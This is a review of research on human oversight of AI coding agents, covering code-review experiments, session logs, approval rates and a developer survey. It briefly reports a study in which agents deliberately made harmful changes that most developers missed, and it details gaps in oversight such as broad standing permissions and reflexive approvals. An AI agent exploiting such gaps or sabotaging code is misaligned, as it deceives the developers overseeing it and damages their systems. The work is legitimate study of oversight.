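The timing of checks matters as well as their number. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes, with either one check at the end or several along the way. Checking along the way reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. As with rollback, a mistake is harder to fix once later work depends on it. This supports reviewing a long coding job in stages, though a command that deletes live data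 still needs a check before it runs.

The experiments do not establish how many prompts a person can answer before their judgment suffers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, but leaves measuring real reviewers to future work. Anthropic's two figures, 17% and 5%, are too few to show whether attention fades steadily or drops after the first few prompts, which a designer would need to know to set a sensible limit.

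## Experiments on reading AI-written code

A person can judge the single command in a permission prompt in seconds, but a diff takes longer to read. Some researchers study this reading by tracking reviewers' eye movements to measure where they look and for how long. Others plant faults in the code and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Reading code with an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to test whether developers read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. The participants were 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes for each.

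The researchers took all the code from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to ensure that people had written it. They chose seven segments of up to 25 lines and labelled some as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files, while other participants saw the same segments without labels. Any difference in how people read a segment therefore came from the label and not from the quality of the code.

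The researchers measured fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of more than 200 milliseconds on one point, long enough for the reader to take in what is there. A saccade is the rapid jump from one fixation to the next. Total fixation time on a segment shows how long someone spent on it. Short saccades suggest that they read closely, and long ones that they skimmed or skipped.

Participants spent longer on labelled code, especially when it was complex. On one six-line segment that took about 15 seconds to read, the label added around 5 seconds, or a third. On a 25-line segment it added 15 seconds, or 60%. On very short or simple segments it made little difference. Saccades, the quick eye movements between points of focus, stayed the same length with or without the label, typically 85 to 110 pixels.

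Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the researchers concluded that they had only spent more time on it. The jumps between their eye fixations stayed the same size, whereas closer, line-by-line reading should have shortened them.

That conclusion depends on how well saccade length measures thoroughness. Someone who reads a function twice in the same way makes saccades of the same length both times, but may understand it better after the second. The experiment cannot show whether the extra time helped, because the researchers did not score the faults people found. They had planted faults and examples of poor style to make the reviews realistic, and told participants that nobody would assess their performance.

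### What reviewers did with the prompt

The label also displayed a prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Seven treated it as documentation and read it first to learn what the code was for, and the other two did both.

Reviewers can look directly for drift from the developer's request by checking the code against the prompt. In one file, the prompt was to convert Celsius to Kelvin, but the description inside the function referred to Fahrenheit. A reviewer comparing the two could notice the mismatch without working through the arithmetic.

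The AI label always came with a prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. People may have spent longer because they distrusted AI, or because they could compare the code with the prompt. In a long session, one prompt may also be a poor record of what the developer asked for, since later messages can change the request. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping the whole conversation available to reviewers.

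Participants also differed in what they looked for. Twenty said they applied the same criteria to all the code, while 12 said they changed theirs for the labelled parts. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If developers trust agents more as the agents improve, they may check the logic less, even though faults in the logic are likely to do the most harm.

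### Other experiments with labels

Earlier eye-tracking studies also found that a label changes where people look. In 2020, before today's coding models, Bertram and colleagues showed reviewers patches labelled as machine-generated. According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch, but the length of their saccades did not change significantly. In 2024, Tang and colleagues studied people checking and repairing code from GitHub Copilot. Those who knew that an AI had written it searched more and looked back and forth between code and comments more often. Knowing this improved their performance but also increased their mental workload, according to Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*.

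In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six patches to a charting program, each labelled with its priority and its author's seniority. The priority label affected how long the students took, and a high priority increased their visual effort, but the label did not affect whether they accepted the patch.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with a note saying whether the author had used AI. The note did not detectably change their ratings of the code or the author, or the number of comments they left. Calling the author senior instead of junior raised the ratings. Nearly all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, so the note may not have seemed important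 to them, and some may not have noticed it. The note also described a human author using an AI tool, not an agent working alone.

Labeling code as AI-written is therefore an unreliable way to make people review it more carefully. Labels are likely to help even less in a long agent session, where the agent may have written every line and the label wouldn't distinguish one part of the diff from another.

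### Hidden faults and passing tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured whether people caught a coding agent's faults. They asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, to complete six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a hidden defect but passed the tests. They warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

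Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

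In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed this. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have exposed the fault, because the program would report $50 instead of the correct balance of zero.

The researchers traced how far each person got toward finding the hidden defect:

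| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. Of the 43 defects that remained, 34 went unfixed because nobody produced evidence that would have exposed them. In five cases the participant had the evidence but did not understand it, and in four the participant recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

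Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so laziness does not explain most of the misses. Many people reran the existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what might be wrong. To catch more errors, they needed to think of a case that the supplied tests had left out. A diff is of limited help here because it does not show the requirements the agent overlooked.

Passing tests also gave people false confidence. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. One said of the tests and the required check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". A supervisor who rereads only the changes they feel unsure about would skip most of these cases.

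### Time, pauses and recent failures

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is presumably time spent fixing the defect. People who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A tool that measures oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate the more careful reviewer as less active.

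*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when students were given attention checks during programming tasks with an AI autocomplete tool. Students who accepted suggestions more often did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. In both experiments, careful people may have chosen to take longer, so the results do not prove that making someone wait would improve their review.

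Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes and found that, across all the hidden-defect tasks, people made shorter saccades when they resolved the defect. But among the 16 people who resolved one hidden defect and missed the other, saccade length did not differ significantly between the two tasks. This weakens the case for using saccade length to judge thoroughness, as Khojah's team did. The extra time Khojah's participants spent reading may have been more useful than their unchanged saccades suggest.

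A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with failing tests, participants resolved 12 of 24. When they had completed one correct task in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. If it is real, a supervisor who catches the agent in an obvious mistake may have relaxed again by the time a hidden one appears a few hours later.

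Feedback may have had a longer effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. People did extra checking as often as before, but more of them recognized the defects. Practice could also explain some of the gain.

### Explanations that sound right

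Agents usually hand over their work with an explanation of what they did. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether explanations help people judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each looked at ten short functions and judged whether an AI-written assertion about each function's result was correct.

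One function returned the items that two lists had in common, with no duplicates. A faulty assertion checked the result against a separately computed list that kept duplicates from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned [1], but the assertion compared it with [1, 1] and raised an error. The assertion looks plausible unless the reader tries a list with a repeated item.

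Participants identified 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. They had some ability to tell good assertions from bad, but they tended to accept them. Half the assertions were wrong, so the rarity of faults cannot explain this bias.

A rejection would also be a weak sign of a fault if most assertions were correct. Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions and 10 are wrong. At the experiment's rates, a reviewer would reject about 5 of the wrong ones and 23 of the correct ones. A developer who found that most of their objections were mistaken might reasonably object less often.

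Explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Some described the assertion accurately, while others left out a condition, added one or did both. Poor explanations lowered the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with accurate ones. They also raised average confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.25. Reviewers may do better if they examine the code before reading the agent's summary, though the experiment did not test that order.

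The functions were short, and older models had written the assertions. Current agents probably make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers still have to recognize the ones that remain. Developers who review an agent's tests instead of all its code have the same problem, because a wrong test can look as convincing as a wrong program.

### Larger changes and later files

None of these experiments varied the size of an agent's change. The closest evidence about people comes from project records, which are not specific to AI. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, if half the files in a ten-file change received comments, about 14% of the files in a 30-file change would.

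In Fregnan's earlier experiment, reviewers were less likely to catch one kind of fault when its file came last. In Rahman and colleagues' records, files listed later were also slightly more likely to need a bug fix afterward, from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth. Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes, and both very small and very large ones had higher rates. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need fixing later, so the number of comments is a poor measure of review quality.

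Large changes are probably hard to review for reasons besides tiredness, because AI reviewers have trouble with them too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real pull requests containing bugs that people later confirmed. The reviewers were less effective on larger and more varied changes, and on bugs that required reasoning across separate parts of the code. The test counted only each reviewer's top five comments, which may have made large changes look harder than they were.

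The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the merge. The original review had missed those bugs, so a second check by an AI could catch many faults that people miss. The same AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge, so a team that replaced its human reviewers with it would have missed about a fifth of the bugs those people caught.

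### The sixth hour

The main gap in this research is that the sessions were short. Khojah's participants read about 310 lines in about an hour. The order of the files had no clear effect on how long they looked at the code, which is some evidence that attention holds up for an hour but little evidence about longer sessions. Dissanayake's participants typically spent minutes on each task and did better in the second half. Neither experiment required anyone to understand a change spread across dozens of files, or to remember decisions made hours earlier.

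Experimenters also have good reason to keep fatigue out of their results. Kaufman and Murali limited each person to ten assertions because participants in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. The main experiment took 45 to 60 minutes, so their figures come from people they had deliberately kept from getting tired.

In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers worked with AI agents for about five hours each, and 94% failed to detect harmful changes the agent had made deliberately.

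Review records can cover longer periods than experiments. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), for instance, follows 400 people through repeated reviews of agents' pull requests, but it measures their approvals and comments, not the faults they missed. To test whether reviewers catch a smaller share of faults as the working day goes on, researchers would have to plant known faults at different hours.

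Such an experiment would need many reviews if faults were as rare as they are in practice. If the catch rate fell from 40% in the first hour to 20% in the sixth, researchers would need about 80 reviews of faulty changes in each of those hours to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standards. If one change in 50 were faulty, that would mean about 4,000 reviews in each hour. Planting a fault in every other change would cut the number to about 160, but it would also make the faults easier to catch, because reviewers miss rare faults more often.

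## Records of how people supervise agents

The companies that make coding agents hold records of far more reviews than researchers could pay for in an experiment with planted faults. These records cover what people did, such as approving a command or stopping the agent. But nobody planted faults in these sessions, so we don't know how many faults people missed and can't calculate the share they caught.

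### Turn lengths and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

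A long turn does not always contain much work to supervise. Jellyfish Research studied companies' use of Claude Code in spring 2026 and put the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes. One agent in its sample ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Anthropic also compared users by experience, which it measured by how many sessions they had completed.

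| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The two rows use different units. Anthropic later counted about four turns in a typical session. If interruptions occurred at random, a rate of 5% per turn would mean that 19% of four-turn sessions had at least one interruption, and a rate of 9% would mean that 31% did.

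The table also compares people by experience, not by date. The auto-approve figures cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

### Active monitoring or less checking

Anthropic thinks experienced users interrupt agents more often than new users because they supervise differently. New users approve each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, experienced users may check less overall and interrupt more often only because they give the agent harder work. Anthropic accepts that harder tasks may contribute. It also notes that the default settings at the time made new users approve every action, so some of the change may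 reflect people adjusting those settings.

A rough calculation suggests that the switch to auto-approve does not fully explain the rise in interruptions. Let m be the interruption rate in manual sessions and a the rate in auto-approved ones, and assume that neither rate changes with experience and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Then 0.8m + 0.2a = 5% for newer users and 0.6m + 0.4a = 9% for experienced ones, so m = 1% and a = 21%. People would have to interrupt auto-approved sessions 21 times as often as manual ones. Some increase makes sense, because people in manual sessions can also stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but one that large is hard to believe, so the work or the users probably changed too.

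An interruption shows that someone was present, but often not that they had caught a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

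*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, using almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed a tool that records and publishes their work with agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of these turns. That rate held steady over time, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, measured across all agents in the collection, rose from under 20% to over 50%.

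Users often objected, but usually after the agent had finished. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. A user who waits until the end of a 20-second turn to object loses almost nothing, but would lose much more by waiting through a ten-hour turn. These records contain too few turns that long to show what people do during them.

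Many of the interruptions came before the agent had changed any code. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just left planning mode, a step that made up only 0.1% of all its actions. The user had presumably seen the plan and wanted a different one, which is useful oversight but not monitoring of work in progress.

Baumann and colleagues caution that their sample consists of early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool, and a language model labelled the objections.

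Other figures suggest that people check less during the work, though each has another explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have had less to correct. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic treats both percentages as upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

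In Jellyfish Research's data, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Low supervision means the person was active for no more than 30% of the turn. In a 94-minute turn, a developer would need to be active for more than 28 minutes to exceed that threshold, and someone who read the output without typing would probably count as inactive.

The records make it fairly clear that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience, but they don't establish whether people watch the agent instead. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and a turn that someone watched closely looks the same in the log as one that ran while they were away.

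### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

When Anthropic announced in August that its automated check would become the default, it published figures on how people had used manual approval. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

Many users had also given the agent standing permission to run certain shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule, such as one that allows "npm test", removes one routine question. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` removes nearly all of them, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. It would let this command run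 without a prompt:

```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('customer_records')"
```

The command deletes a folder and everything in it. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have rules like the Python one. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. About 48% of active users had given the agent nearly unlimited permission in the shell in the first case, and about 24% in the second.

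Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure is weaker evidence of habits, because it appears to include anyone who had done either even once.

Because of these settings, the 97% covers only the questions that the agent still asked. A developer who allows all Python commands decides once, perhaps in the first week, and never sees the later commands which that decision covers.

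### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without thinking. They may well do so, but the rate alone cannot establish it. Suppose the user should refuse 300 of 10,000 prompts, and compare two imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt and never errs | 300 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
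| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 9 | 291 | 97% | 3% |

A reviewer who catches every bad request and one who catches almost none can both approve 97% of prompts. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know which requests were bad. In ordinary use, bad requests are probably much rarer than 3%, in which case even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%. Most real refusals would then have other causes, such as a user preferring a different command or changing their mind. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention, because the experimenters knew which commands were dangerous.

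The 39% rejection rate for plans calls for the same caution. It suggests that people read plans more closely than prompts, which makes sense because a misunderstanding is easiest to correct at that stage. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a developer may reject one to add a detail or choose another library, without having found anything wrong. Some of these rejections may also be the same events as the interruptions that Baumann and colleagues found at the end of planning.

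Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also suggests that people concentrate on the plan. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and uses a model to list the decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 10 actions per prompt overall, but about 5 for users the model rated as novices at the task and 12 for those it rated as experts. The people best able to judge the agent's work therefore also let it do more between messages.

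If people do use their judgment mostly on plans, they are well placed to catch a misunderstood request but less likely to catch a fault in the details, such as rounding a price the wrong way, because plans usually leave such details out.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, its automated check, in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

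Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode was used in 10,000 sessions, and 10 in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. More auto mode sessions might be flagged if, for example, the systems reacted to attempts that auto mode had blocked. The bias could also run the other way, making the true gap larger. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, a figure that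 would help show whether the comparison is biased.

Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Someone working on a live system, where a mistake does more damage than in a test project, might prefer to approve each step, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode also lets the agent work longer without stopping. If its sessions contained more actions, they had more chances for something to go wrong, which makes their lower rate more impressive.

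It is also unclear how often users in the manual group saw a prompt for the harmful action. Because so many users keep broad standing permissions, some of these commands may have run without one. The study therefore compares auto mode with manual approval as people actually set it up. This is relevant to choosing a default, but it is little evidence of how auto mode compares with a developer who reads every prompt.

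### Reviews of agents' pull requests

Fewer approval prompts during the work can mean more code to review afterward. According to Anthropic, auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though the most productive developers may also have been the first to switch. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that adopting successive kinds of AI coding tools raised commits by 180% in total but software releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, including review.

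GitHub keeps a public record of reviews in open-source projects. Several research teams have used the AIDev dataset, which identifies pull requests that agents wrote. Its most studied part contains 33,596 pull requests created between December 2024 and July 2025 in 2,807 fairly popular projects. These pull requests predate the day-long sessions of 2026.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted who had reviewed these pull requests and compared agents' pull requests with people's in projects that had both. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

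| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both | People's pull requests, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Across all the projects, people took part in the recorded review of only 15.9% of the agents' pull requests. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, they took part in the recorded review of 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. This similarity weakens the case that the low overall figure reflects neglect of AI-written code. Whether a pull request received a recorded review seems to have depended more on the project than on who wrote the code.

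About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of their comments on human pull requests. Excluding those instructions and routine automation messages, people left about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. These totals still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

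*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%. Of the 9,403 comments, 2,735 remained after the researchers removed those from bots, bare acknowledgements and other comments without a request.

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Khelifi and colleagues compared closed pull requests written by agents and by people in projects that had both. They found that people intervened in a smaller share of the agents' pull requests. For both groups, the median pull request had no comments on specific lines.

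### One person as author and reviewer

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, used the same dataset but reached what looks like the opposite result. They examined 25,264 merged or closed pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code. In 78.9% of them, a single person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and no person added code. On these figures, nearly nine in ten agent pull requests had exactly one human overseer, whereas Duma's team found recorded human review in fewer than two in ten.

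Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Raida and Hou count people who merged or closed a pull request among its participants, so a "reviewer" in their data need not have written a review. Their count of human committers may also be too high. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the account of whoever started the agent. Raida and Hou removed commits that carried an agent's name, but they would count an agent's unnamed commit as the developer's own. Someone who launches Codex and clicks "merge" could therefore appear as both reviewer and committer without having read or written any of the code.

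Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes the typical case as a developer who reads the agent's code, fixes any problems and merges it. The data support the claim that developers merge the code, but the article only assumes that they read it.

The finding that one person usually handles the whole process is better supported. It matters for oversight because that person has often asked for the feature and wants it finished, which is the conflict of roles that Sterz and colleagues warn about. Raida told Help Net Security that small teams mostly kept to one reviewer even when they had more than 30 agent pull requests in three months.

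Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that involved several people. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a second reviewer, because single-person pull requests were most often new features, while those with several people were most often fixes. The data also stop at the merge, so they don't include bugs that appeared later.

### Reading that leaves no trace

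GitHub's records begin when someone opens a pull request, but a developer may already have checked the code by then. For example, two developers might each ask an agent to change a login page. One reads the diff in the editor and has the agent fix a mistake before opening a pull request and merging it. The other opens a pull request and merges it unread. Neither change has a recorded review on GitHub. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that a missing review record does not mean that nobody looked.

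In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 39.7% of agent pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. When an agent works through the developer's own account, the developer is listed as the author, so the first figure leaves out any comments by the person most likely to have checked the work.

A reviewer can type "lgtm" in a few seconds without reading the code, so a recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone read it. Session logs are better evidence, because they include the conversation that led to the code. In one session that Baumann and colleagues describe, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user sent back a screenshot of the feature still failing. The user had clearly checked the result by running the program, but may never have opened the diff.

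This kind of checking can miss faults that don't show on the screen. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on the code before and after each commit. Commits introduced 0.47 possible security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines in sessions where the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, 0.15 where people and agents had shared the writing, and 0.12 where people had written everything. Users objected to the agent's work about equally often in all three kinds of session. The projects may have differed in other ways, and not all of a scanner's findings are real vulnerabilities, but frequent objections evidently did not keep these problems out.

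To find out whether anyone read a diff, researchers would need records from the editor, such as which parts of the diff appeared on the screen and for how long. These records would not prove that a person understood a line, but researchers could use them to identify lines that nobody could have read.

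## What developers report about supervising agents

Few researchers have editor records of that kind, so most ask developers how they review an agent's work. Developers can also describe things that no log contains, such as how tiring reviewing is or why they approved a command, but they cannot report faults they never noticed.

### A survey of 203 agent users

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited for five weeks in August and September 2026, through social media (mainly LinkedIn) and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents from either source could receive $6. The researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the responses.

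| Stage of screening | Responses left |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 583 |
| After removing incomplete answers, duplicates, failed attention checks, self-declared bots and other invalid entries | 461 |
| After removing social media responses completed in under 13 minutes | 210 |
| After checking suspicious responses by hand | 203 |

The minimum completion time removed more responses than any other check, cutting 251 of the 379 that remained from social media. Pilot testers had typically taken 24 minutes, and the social media responses fell into two groups, one much faster than the other. No Prolific response was suspiciously fast. One of the seven responses rejected by hand included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

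Such strict screening probably removed some honest people who answer quickly, and it may have missed some careful fakes. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so fakes are less likely to have produced them.

The typical respondent had used agents for a year, and half used them daily. Nearly four in five used Claude Code. Only 53% worked as software developers or engineers, and 64% of those who gave a country lived in the United States. The respondents were volunteers, and the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

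### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In describing how they review an agent's code, 63% of respondents said they compare it with the requirements, 56% said they inspect diffs and 38% said they rely on automated tests. While 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce, 52% said they carefully review most or all of it, so at least a fifth must have given both answers. Some of them may limit the agent to a pace they can follow, and others may have a loose standard for careful review.

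Wu and colleagues then asked people how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of those who responded, 64% said they often do so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other respondents. The difference is not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to rule out a real one. If the true figure for the others is 67%, the figure for careful reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. A large protective effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. Until there is better data, teams should not assume that their most careful code reviewers also read the commands.

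Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long respondents had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other respondents for six of the seven types of action.

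Approving something without close review can be sensible. A developer who has seen the same harmless web search 50 times risks little by approving it without a close look, and the researchers treat the answers as habits rather than mistakes. They did not ask about standing permissions. A developer who has allowed every shell command in advance sees no prompts for them, and could truthfully say that they seldom approve one carelessly. Anthropic also began making its automated check the default in Claude Code that August, so some respondents may have been answering fewer prompts than before.

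### The link with inspecting diffs

One habit did go with more careful approval. Compared with other respondents, people who inspect diffs less often approved these four types of action without close review:

- reading passwords or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or confidential data
- changing deployment, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

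The links were modest. In a random pair of respondents where one inspects diffs and the other doesn't, the one who inspects diffs is 25 to 33 percentage points more likely than the other to give the stricter answer about one of these types of action, depending on the type.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. That could be true of production settings, which are often stored in files. It is less plausible for passwords, because an agent can read a password from a file without changing the file, and a diff doesn't show reads.

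Cautious developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to approve commands carefully. Imagine 100 cautious developers, of whom 80% inspect diffs and 20% approve commands casually, and 100 relaxed ones, for whom the figures are 40% and 60%. Assume that inspecting diffs has no effect on approval in either group. Of the 120 developers who inspect diffs, 40 (33%) would approve casually, as would 40 of the 80 who don't (50%). A survey would find a clear link, but persuading a relaxed developer to inspect more diffs wouldn't change how they approve commands.

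If caution explained the link, people who call themselves careful code reviewers should also have approved fewer actions casually, but the survey found no clear sign of that. Developers may report accurately whether they inspect diffs, since that is a definite act, but overrate how carefully they review. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly choose which developers see diffs, then compare the commands each group approves.

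### Less work, but tiring work

Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they had not written ranked first, at 59%, followed closely by keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% feared being blamed for code they only partly understood or that no longer felt like their own. Approving such code was slightly more common among people who found it demanding to monitor agents alongside other tasks or to handle interruptions. The correlations were weak (about 0.2), and because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show which came first.

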